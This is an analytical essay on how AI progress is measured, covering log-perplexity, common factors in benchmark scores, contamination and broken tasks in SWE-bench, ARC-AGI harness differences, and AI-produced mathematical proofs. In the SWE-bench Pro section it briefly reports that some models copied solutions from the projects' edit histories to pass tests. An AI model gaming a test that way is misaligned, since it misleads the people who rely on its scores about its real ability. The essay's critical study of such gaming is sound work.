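Christiano now asks what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. He thinks it is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but companies are investing far more in automating it. The summary of his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) predicts much faster progress within the next year or two. He and Yudkowsky still disagree about how such a change would happen, but their expectations for the next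 few years are now much closer.

Yudkowsky's argument has gaps too. It gave no date and no way to recognise the model that would cross the threshold, so it is compatible with almost any sequence of modest improvements. He complained that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's perplexity graph, but the same complaint applies equally to his account of apes.

Gradual progress was also supposed to give people time to react. thezvi argues that many people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already described how fast their own work was going. If that is right, even many specialists were slow to act on the warning.

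The output test is still undecided, but it may be settled soon. World output has recently grown about 3 percent a year. After two years at that rate, it would have to grow about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028. So if superintelligence arrived within a year and the economy doubled during 2029, Christiano would almost certainly lose by his own test. Under his current forecast, that outcome is quite possible.

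## Is there a smooth measure of general ability in AI systems?

The number of parameters in a model may be as poor a guide to what AI will achieve as brain size was for humans. The two main candidates for a more direct measure of general ability are log-perplexity, which is a model's average error in predicting text, and a common factor in benchmark scores, similar to the g factor in people.

### How log-perplexity works

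Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token. The model reads "I" and assigns a probability to every possible next word, including "really", then does the same for "like" and "chocolate". Suppose it gave those three words probabilities of 20, 50 and 5 percent. The log-perplexity is the average of their negative natural logarithms:

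(1.61 + 0.69 + 3.00) / 3 ≈ 1.77.

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 100 percent would score 0. This model's score of 1.77 corresponds to a perplexity of e^1.77, or about 5.9, so it was roughly as unsure as someone choosing among six equally likely words.

Better prediction also allows better compression. If a model assigns a token probability p, a computer can store that token in about log₂(1/p) bits, so likelier tokens take fewer bits. This is why Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor.

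### OpenAI's series

Pachocki published his figures in the OpenAI post on 22 November 2026. He measured them on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The third column converts each figure into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
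| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Unnamed later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | New abilities he can't yet name |

These small differences compound over many tokens. On a typical passage of 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the actual text about three million times as much probability as GPT-4 does, since e^(0.15 × 100) ≈ 3.3 million.

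Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the series, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would take about five months to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the faster rate, and nearly three years at the slower one.

Pachocki's main argument for his shared benchmark is that it should stay informative when ordinary tests don't. Nobody would learn much by giving GPT-2 a modern coding test, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the tests people used for GPT-3. He also points out that many new abilities appeared as the benchmark's single score fell. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples, and models scoring below 0.8 became very good at cybersecurity and mathematics.

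However, log-perplexity barely moved during some of the fastest progress on record. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. In that period, the time horizon measured by METR rose from four minutes to several hours. GPT-4.5 also scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later, yet GPT-4.5 did slightly worse than the small reasoning model o1-mini on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. Log-perplexity clearly didn't track the performance people perceived from 2023 to 2025, though Raschka finds it fascinating how well it still tracks perceived performance.

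Pachocki acknowledges that this is because log-perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining. This is a serious problem for the limits he proposes. A developer that had agreed to stop at a certain log-perplexity could keep making its models much more capable with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for most of those three years.

### Why two log-perplexities are hard to compare

Pachocki also admits that scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. Each company trains on different data and tests on different text. Most also use their own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and this alone can change the score. For example, if one tokenizer splits a passage into 100 tokens and a model has an average error of 0.90 per token, its total error is 90. If another tokenizer splits the same passage into 90 tokens, an equally good model with the same total error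 has an average of 1.00.

A change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could distort OpenAI's own series too. thezvi reports a concern that the figures don't correct for it. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually produces fewer tokens, so the change could have hidden some real improvement and made the line look flatter. The change couldn't easily explain the steep fall in 2026 if OpenAI's later models kept the same tokenizer. thezvi doubts Toby Ord's suspicion that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doesn't rule it out, partly because the test set is small.

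Scores from different companies' models can sometimes be compared directly. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. PYMNTS reports him as saying that companies' scores aren't directly comparable, but he made an exception here because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the test set and both models use the same tokenizer. For other companies, he suggests bits per byte, which divides the total information by the size of the file instead of the number of tokens. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes another way to correct for different tokenizers.

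Neither correction addresses the choice of text. A company could lower its score by putting more code into its training data, even if the model got no better at medicine or law. Pachocki says he chose code because OpenAI relies on those figures most, and he warns that they are a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. The series measures how well models predict one company's code, and its link to general ability could change whenever the training data changes.

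### Fewer errors, lower score?

Pachocki lists as another weakness that most users don't care about predicting the next token. A model can even make fewer mistakes and get a worse perplexity score. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that a more confident model gets a better perplexity score only if its accuracy rises enough to match the increase in confidence.

Suppose every token is a choice between two options. One model always assigns 70 percent probability to its top option and is right 70 percent of the time, so its log-perplexity is 0.61. Another assigns 99 percent to its top option and is right 80 percent of the time. The second model makes fewer mistakes, but its log-perplexity is worse, at 0.93, because each confident mistake raises the average so much.

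The last weakness on Pachocki's list is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some parts of code, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, are unpredictable even for an ideal reader. If that floor were zero, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 16 percent of the avoidable error, and going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove another 11 percent of what remained. If the floor were 0.6, those two steps would remove 48 and 50 percent. Pachocki expects smaller gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so he doesn't treat equal drops as equal progress.

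thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but points out that almost everything about these models improves over time. Any two quantities that improve together will look related, so it is difficult to say whether the low score caused the breakthrough in mathematics.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity. Researchers have argued about such surprises since Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. Kearns describes one of its examples in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025): small models failed at modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders),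 and accuracy began to rise suddenly once training compute passed about 10^22 operations.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 50 percent of the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts, so it would probably score zero on a hundred-question test. At 90 percent per step, it completes the task 0.9^10 ≈ 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step, about 90 percent of the time.

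"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92 percent of the apparently sudden abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When GPT-3 models received partial credit for arithmetic answers that were close to correct, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement.

That doesn't make partial credit the correct score. Someone who needs a ten-step proof can't use one with a false step.

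Later work found that changing the scoring method doesn't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on the same data. Models with the same pretraining error did equally well on other tasks, whatever their size. On some of those tasks, models did no better than guessing until the error fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring.

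This is the best experimental support for Pachocki's view that prediction error determines when abilities appear. But Du and colleagues kept the data, tokenizer and model design fixed. OpenAI changed all three over almost four years, so a threshold that held for one generation of its models might not hold for the next.

Some jumps are also easier to predict than Wei and colleagues thought. As Kearns reports, Ruan and colleagues (2024) used the benchmark scores of weaker models to predict how well stronger ones would do, including on some of the supposedly emergent tasks. Their predictions were more accurate than those based only on training compute or model size. A forecaster still needs to choose a task and find models that can do at least a little of it, so this method can't predict the abilities Pachocki is warning about, which developers may not be testing for.

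### One factor in many test scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and people's scores on mental tests show the same pattern. Burnell and colleagues (2023), Ilić and Gignac (2024), and Ruan and colleagues each tried to identify a few underlying abilities from such scores. Kearns compares these three attempts with a new analysis of 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-bench.

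| Analysis | Models | Average correlation between tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 0.56 | 33% of shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 0.73 | 66% of all variation |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | not given | about 80% of all variation |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 0.64 | 72% of shared variation |

Shared variation includes only what all the factors in an analysis explain together, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. An average correlation of 0.64 across 19 tests corresponds to a first principal component that explains about 66 percent of all the variation. In people, g explains about 40 to 50 percent. A single dimension therefore explains more of the variation among AI models than among people.

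Ilić and Gignac named their factor "Artificial General Ability", but a strong common factor doesn't have to be an ability. For example, rich countries tend to have better hospitals and win more Olympic medals than poor ones. A factor analysis of hospital quality and medal counts across countries would find a common factor, but it would mostly measure wealth rather than a talent shared by surgeons and rowers.

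The size of a model could play the role of wealth, since bigger models usually get better scores in every subject. Most developers also train on much the same public text, so a better way to filter that text can improve history and programming scores together. Developers work on many popular benchmarks at the same time, too. If a company hires twice as many people to prepare training problems in law, biology and mathematics, its scores may rise in all three even if practice in one subject does nothing for the others.

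The samples can also make the factor look better established than it is, because many public models are slightly altered copies of the same few originals. Ilić and Gignac cut their list from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove such near-duplicates. Kearns removed only models with incomplete results, so his 4,395 models provide much less independent evidence than 4,395 people would.

### Separating size from ability

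Kearns wants to establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If two mathematics tests both measure mathematical ability, their scores should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a history test. If scores on all the tests correlate equally well with one another, they give no evidence for a separate mathematical ability.

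Kearns's statistical model separates an AI system's size, its underlying abilities, and its scores. Size influences the abilities, and the abilities influence the scores, with room for error at both steps. When the link between ability and score is S-shaped, three smaller factors, with 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation, replace the factor that had 72 percent. The first covers mostly simple counting and parsing. The second covers sarcasm and everyday causal reasoning, among other things, and the third covers keeping track of changes over many steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's work is best explained as a stand-in for size.

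His results only partly support that. When he used the S-shaped link but left size out, he got almost the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 percent. So the big factor seems to have broken up because he changed the curve, not because he included size. When he removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. By the same calculation as before, a single component would still account for about half the variation. Something besides the number of parameters makes models good or bad at many tasks at once, although it could be better training data.

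The three factors may not be separate abilities either. Each starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before, so they could partly reflect whether tasks are easy, medium or hard.

Kearns also tested whether his estimates could predict scores on a task he had left out. He used the weakest 80 percent of models to predict the scores of the strongest 20 percent. His average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Predictions based on size alone did much worse, with an error of 3.56. Scores on other tasks therefore contain useful information that size doesn't, which counts against equating the general factor with size.

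The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single capability score. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues' version of the method accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores. A single number is therefore a good summary of benchmark performance, but this result can't show whether the number reflects one general ability or many abilities that developers improve together.

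The index and log-perplexity also show progress speeding up at different times. The best score on the index began rising faster around April 2024, when OpenAI's log-perplexity was nearly flat. In 2026, log-perplexity began falling seven times faster, while the index kept rising at about the same rate. If both were good measures of the same ability, they should have changed pace at roughly the same time. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning drove the benchmark gains of 2024 and 2025 and that better pretraining has contributed more since then. If so, neither curve alone shows how fast general ability is growing.

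### Scoring AI against human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from decades of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, so an AGI would score 100.

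| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which would be extremely strange in a healthy adult. Neither a single factor nor log-perplexity can show this unevenness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total can hide it too, because a system could score 90 and still have something like amnesia. The total also depends on how they combine the ten scores, since GPT-5 would get zero if they multiplied the scores instead of adding them.

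The list of abilities may not suit AI, because psychologists derived it from differences between people. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort AI benchmark results into several abilities from the same theory and couldn't find an acceptable fit. Human abilities are still a sensible checklist for judging whether AI can replace a person, but there is little evidence that AI abilities divide up the same way.

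The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already gets the maximum mathematics score of 10, so a model that solves open mathematical problems can't score higher. The scale therefore can't measure the progress that impressed Pachocki most.

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, but its scores for storing memories, retrieving them and speed were the same as GPT-4's. Those three abilities account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacked, so the overall gain doesn't support a simple extrapolation, which would have a model reaching 100 in early 2029.

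## Do higher benchmark scores show broader ability or better fit to the tests?

A model's benchmark score can rise without the model getting better at anything else. The test questions may have been in its training data, or developers may have trained it on that kind of question. The questions or the marking may be faulty, or the harness may have improved. Targeted training at least gives the model the tested skill, whereas a memorised answer isn't evidence of any skill.

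### When the answers are online

SWE-bench Verified, one of the coding benchmarks in the AI 2027 forecasts, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a bug report or feature request, along with the code as it was before programmers made the change, and writes its own fix. It doesn't see the tests used to check the fix. But the projects and their fixes are public, so AI developers can easily collect them along with the rest of their training data.

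OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for memorised answers in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 prompted each model about each problem over 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out memorised material. All three models could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for at least some tasks. In one case Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 answers each model had memorised.

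OpenAI also audited the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16 percent of the whole benchmark. Most often, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

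Memorised answers help most on these flawed problems. One problem's tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which its description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's later history. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which add 6.2 percentage points to its score on a 500-problem benchmark. The best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. Memorisation could account for a gain of that size, though earlier models had probably memorised some answers too.

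### The replacement had broken tasks too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable.

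Some of the faults make the benchmark too easy, because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass. By the engineers' count, 66 percent of the tasks were sound, and weak tests were the main fault in another 9 percent. A model that passed every task in both groups would score about 75 percent. To reach 80.3 percent, it also had to pass at least 5 percent of the tasks despite other faults, either by guessing what the tests required or by knowing the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

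Even so, broken tasks can't explain most of the rise. If we subtract 34 percentage points for broken tasks from the later score and nothing from the earlier one, the pass rate still doubles, from 23 to 46 percent. Memorised answers could explain some of the remaining gain, but OpenAI's earlier check found them much less often in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. Coding ability almost certainly improved a lot, though by less than the published scores suggest.

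### What 445 benchmarks were measuring

A benchmark with no leaks and no broken tasks can still measure the wrong thing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of language-model benchmarks, meaning whether they measure what they are meant to measure, in *Measuring what Matters*. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and an AI model to cut these to 522. Then 29 experts chose and reviewed 445 of them.

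For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its creators drew. The team had 46 papers reviewed twice to check consistency. Agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages don't mean much.

The weaknesses were common. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 percent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and only 16 percent used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

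Leaving out error estimates matters most when scores are close. A model that scores 80 percent on 500 questions has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a two-point lead could easily be luck. A rise from 23 to 80 percent is too large to be luck, so the choice of questions is a bigger problem there. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

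The review covers conference papers up to 2024. It may leave out some influential benchmarks that companies published themselves, and it doesn't show whether the best-known tests are better or worse than average.

### Skill and the ability to learn skills

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks the usual approach to testing is wrong from the start. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is not intelligence, because developers can buy skill. With enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, they can make a program excellent at chess that can do nothing else. Its skill mostly reflects the intelligence of the people who built it. For Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. Much simplified, his formula is

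intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

An ordinary benchmark would give equal marks to two systems that start with the same prior knowledge and reach the same skill at the same new game, even if one needed far more experience. If the numerator is 12 for both and their prior knowledge counts as 2 units, a system that needs 2 units of experience scores 12 / (2 + 2) = 3, while one that needs 58 scores 12 / (2 + 58) = 0.2.

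The definition is hard to apply because nobody can measure everything a person or a language model knew beforehand. Chollet's solution was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a test that requires as little prior knowledge as possible. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solvers need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

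For years, scaling barely raised scores. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with far more computation.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combined several rules in each puzzle, and even reasoning models' scores fell back to a few percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77 percent 11 months later. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 percent, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness.

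### One model, two scores

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes both harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves, and the software summarises the history when it gets too long.

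OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out much of the game again each turn.

| Model and reasoning effort | Test set | Private reasoning deleted | Private reasoning kept |
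|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to a second one raised Astra's best score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent without any change to the model. Astra scored higher in the second harness with reasoning effort set to "none" than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports widely compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. When both models are scored in the Standard harness, the rise is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still very large for two models tested within a few months of each other.

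OpenAI's products keep the model's reasoning, so the higher score better reflects what customers get. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what is worth writing down, and the lower score measures that ability. But deleting a person's thoughts after every move would handicap them too, so the 37-point gap seems to come more from removing a handicap than from giving the model outside help with the puzzles.

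### Did the sceptics lose?

ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more moves than a person. When its reasoning was kept, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent, because the score depends on efficiency as well as on finishing.

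That still falls short of Chollet's definition, which also takes into account what the player learned before the game. ARC Prize counts only the moves a player makes inside it. Outsiders don't know how much practice Astra had on similar games. People also bring years of experience, and perhaps useful instincts from evolution, so the full comparison may be impossible.

ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, which is consistent with its statement at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Chollet has also suggested a more general criterion, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, ARC Prize is supposed to make a new test whenever models pass the old one.

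The criterion has a weakness, since one odd task that people find easy but AI can't do could delay the verdict for years. How long each test lasts is still informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. Either the gaps between people and AI are getting harder to find, or developers have become much faster at closing any gap that has a leaderboard, and the scores alone can't show which.

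Sceptics can therefore no longer reasonably claim that language models fail at every puzzle they haven't seen before. Those who think general intelligence requires more than solving such puzzles may still be right, but they should say in advance what result would change their minds.

### Training one skill at a time

Developers can prepare a model for a test without leaked questions by having it practise thousands of similar ones. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel describes companies that build environments where models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says developers have paid experts billions of dollars to write questions and worked answers for particular abilities. Such targeted practice would fit with what Epoch AI found on WeirdML V2, a benchmark whose conditions recent training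 probably hadn't targeted and on which progress showed no acceleration.

Patel thinks this spending reveals something about the models, because most of the preparation is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, as people do. If they won't, he thinks AGI is not close. He notes that a new employee doesn't have to rehearse every program they might use. He also describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a particular kind of cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answers that such tasks differ from one laboratory to the next, and nobody can profitably build a training programme for each of them.

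He considers two objections. One is that it is cheaper to teach a skill once, during training, than separately for every customer. He accepts this for common tools but not for the many things an employee has to learn about a particular company. The other is that developers only need to automate AI research, and the automated researchers will then work out how to make models learn like people. He finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that humans have failed to solve for decades. He also asks why developers would bother teaching models to make PowerPoint slides if that were the plan.

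The slides are weak evidence because they earn money now. A company that expected models to learn on the job within three years would still want to sell models in the meantime, so its spending shows at most what it expects over the next year or two.

A reader gave a better answer in a comment under the essay. After practising in enough varied environments, a model might learn to handle an unfamiliar situation by taking notes as it goes, without further training. Astra did something like this nine months later. It invented a compact notation for each game, recorded the rules it had worked out, and used them to plan. But a game is much simpler than a job, and notes may be a poor substitute for months of experience.

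The comment also suggests that many copies could make up for slow learning. If an AI needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person, 10,000 copies working at once could get that practice in a tenth of the time a person would take. This works for tasks that come up constantly, such as answering customer complaints. The comment gives fighting a war as an exception, because nobody can have 1,000 copies fight 1,000 different wars. Much of what Patel's employees learn on the job is specific to one company and may not come up often enough for many copies to practice it.

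### Languages that nobody speaks

Researchers can also invent tasks that are unlikely to be in any training data. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described made-up languages to five models and asked them to write in those languages without seeing any examples. They were testing the claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words usually appear together. Critics who make this claim often call the models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues.

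In one experiment, researchers gave five models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When they asked for an ordinary English story, the listed pairs made up 0.2 percent of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's median story. When they described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the figure was 57 percent. A model that merely echoed its prompt would have used the pairs about equally often in both cases. Four of the five models showed a clear difference.

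The two hardest tasks were translations. The first had about 15 rules, and the same ending could mark the past tense in one system and the future in another. All five models came closer to the correct answer than random text did. The second had about 17 rules and used mostly digits and punctuation, so the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the Qwen model had a median score of 0.65 when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4o was next best at 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

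These results count against the strongest version of the parrot claim, because a few models sometimes got the translations exactly right. But most of the models did far worse when they couldn't use familiar letters and words, even though there were only slightly more rules, so their ability to follow new rules depended heavily on familiar material. The models are also old. GPT-4o scored about 5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, so its failures are weak evidence about what Astra can do. Its successes still suggest that the parrot claim was already too strong in 2024.

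### Problems with no answer key

Open problems in mathematics are an even better test for memorisation, because nobody has published the answers. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The same day, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved but noted a controversy.

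Several of these results come with code in Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the ones before. Lean doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the problem mathematicians meant. A tiny error in a definition could make a famous problem easy, and Lean would still accept the proof. A person still has to check the statement and confirm that the code matches any paper published with it.

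| Claim | Announced | Outside checking reported by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down (OpenAI) | 8 September | A Cambridge-led team thinks the code reflects a solution, but it doesn't match the paper |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI published the output for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI published the output for experts to study |
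| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI has withheld the proof, and a committee is examining it |
| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Reports differ |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with no outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | 20 November | None |

The mismatch in the first Navier–Stokes proof is probably not fatal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the team that found the mismatch, still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The five physicists on the Yang–Mills committee want to be convinced that the 1,147-page proof is correct before they release it.

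The reports on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, are harder to reconcile. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists have certified the proof. The newspaper's slightly later *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* says nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. Both could be true if the specialists checked only that Lean accepts the code. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99 percent certain the proof was correct. The second Navier–Stokes paper depends on a numerical certificate that its creators haven't released.

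The first Navier–Stokes result has had the most outside scrutiny, the Riemann proof is very likely right, and it is too early to rely on the others. The AI systems may also have worked less independently than it appears. According to The Week's *Proof*, Buckmaster and Alpöge say OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof copied their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach himself, though he says Claude then "far outpaced" him.

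Even if every proof holds up, Chollet's distinction between skill and efficient learning still applies. The Week reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, which is about 100 years of agent time if they all ran throughout. A proof produced this way shows extraordinary skill, but it isn't evidence of efficient learning.

Mathematics also suits this approach unusually well. If only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, a developer with a perfect checker who makes 5,000 attempts has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one correct answer, since 1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993. Without a checker, about five of the 5,000 answers would still be correct, but picking one at random would work only one time in 1,000, even though the model is equally able in both cases.

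Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that models can succeed in other fields where work can be checked quickly and reliably, such as writing software to an exact specification. It is much weaker evidence that they can manage a company or treat a patient, where a bad attempt does damage and the result may take years to appear. The common factor in benchmark scores doesn't establish broad ability, since it could arise from developers improving many skills at once. A gain in a field that developers hadn't trained for and couldn't check automatically would be better evidence.

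## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

A mathematician can give a model a precise problem and have a program check the proof, but most work is less clearly defined and harder to check. Lee points out that in real workplaces, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal can change, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result was good. A model's benchmark scores could therefore rise for years while it improved much more slowly at the work people want done. Alternatively, its performance at real work could follow its benchmark scores after a delay.

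### What the tests leave out

METR listed several ways its original tasks differed from real ones, and Witkin quotes the list. A program had to be able to score every task, so none could depend much on taste or judgment. No task involved working with or against another agent. Few required the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and few penalised mistakes.

The cost of mistakes can matter more than the success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 percent of its tasks and earns a company $100 for each success. If failures cost nothing, 100 attempts bring in $8,000. If each failure costs $500, perhaps because a customer gets the wrong refund, the 20 failures cost $10,000 and the company loses $2,000. The agent would score 80 percent on a benchmark in both cases.

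Feedback on real work is also often much slower. Someone who chooses a research direction may not learn for a year whether it was a good one.

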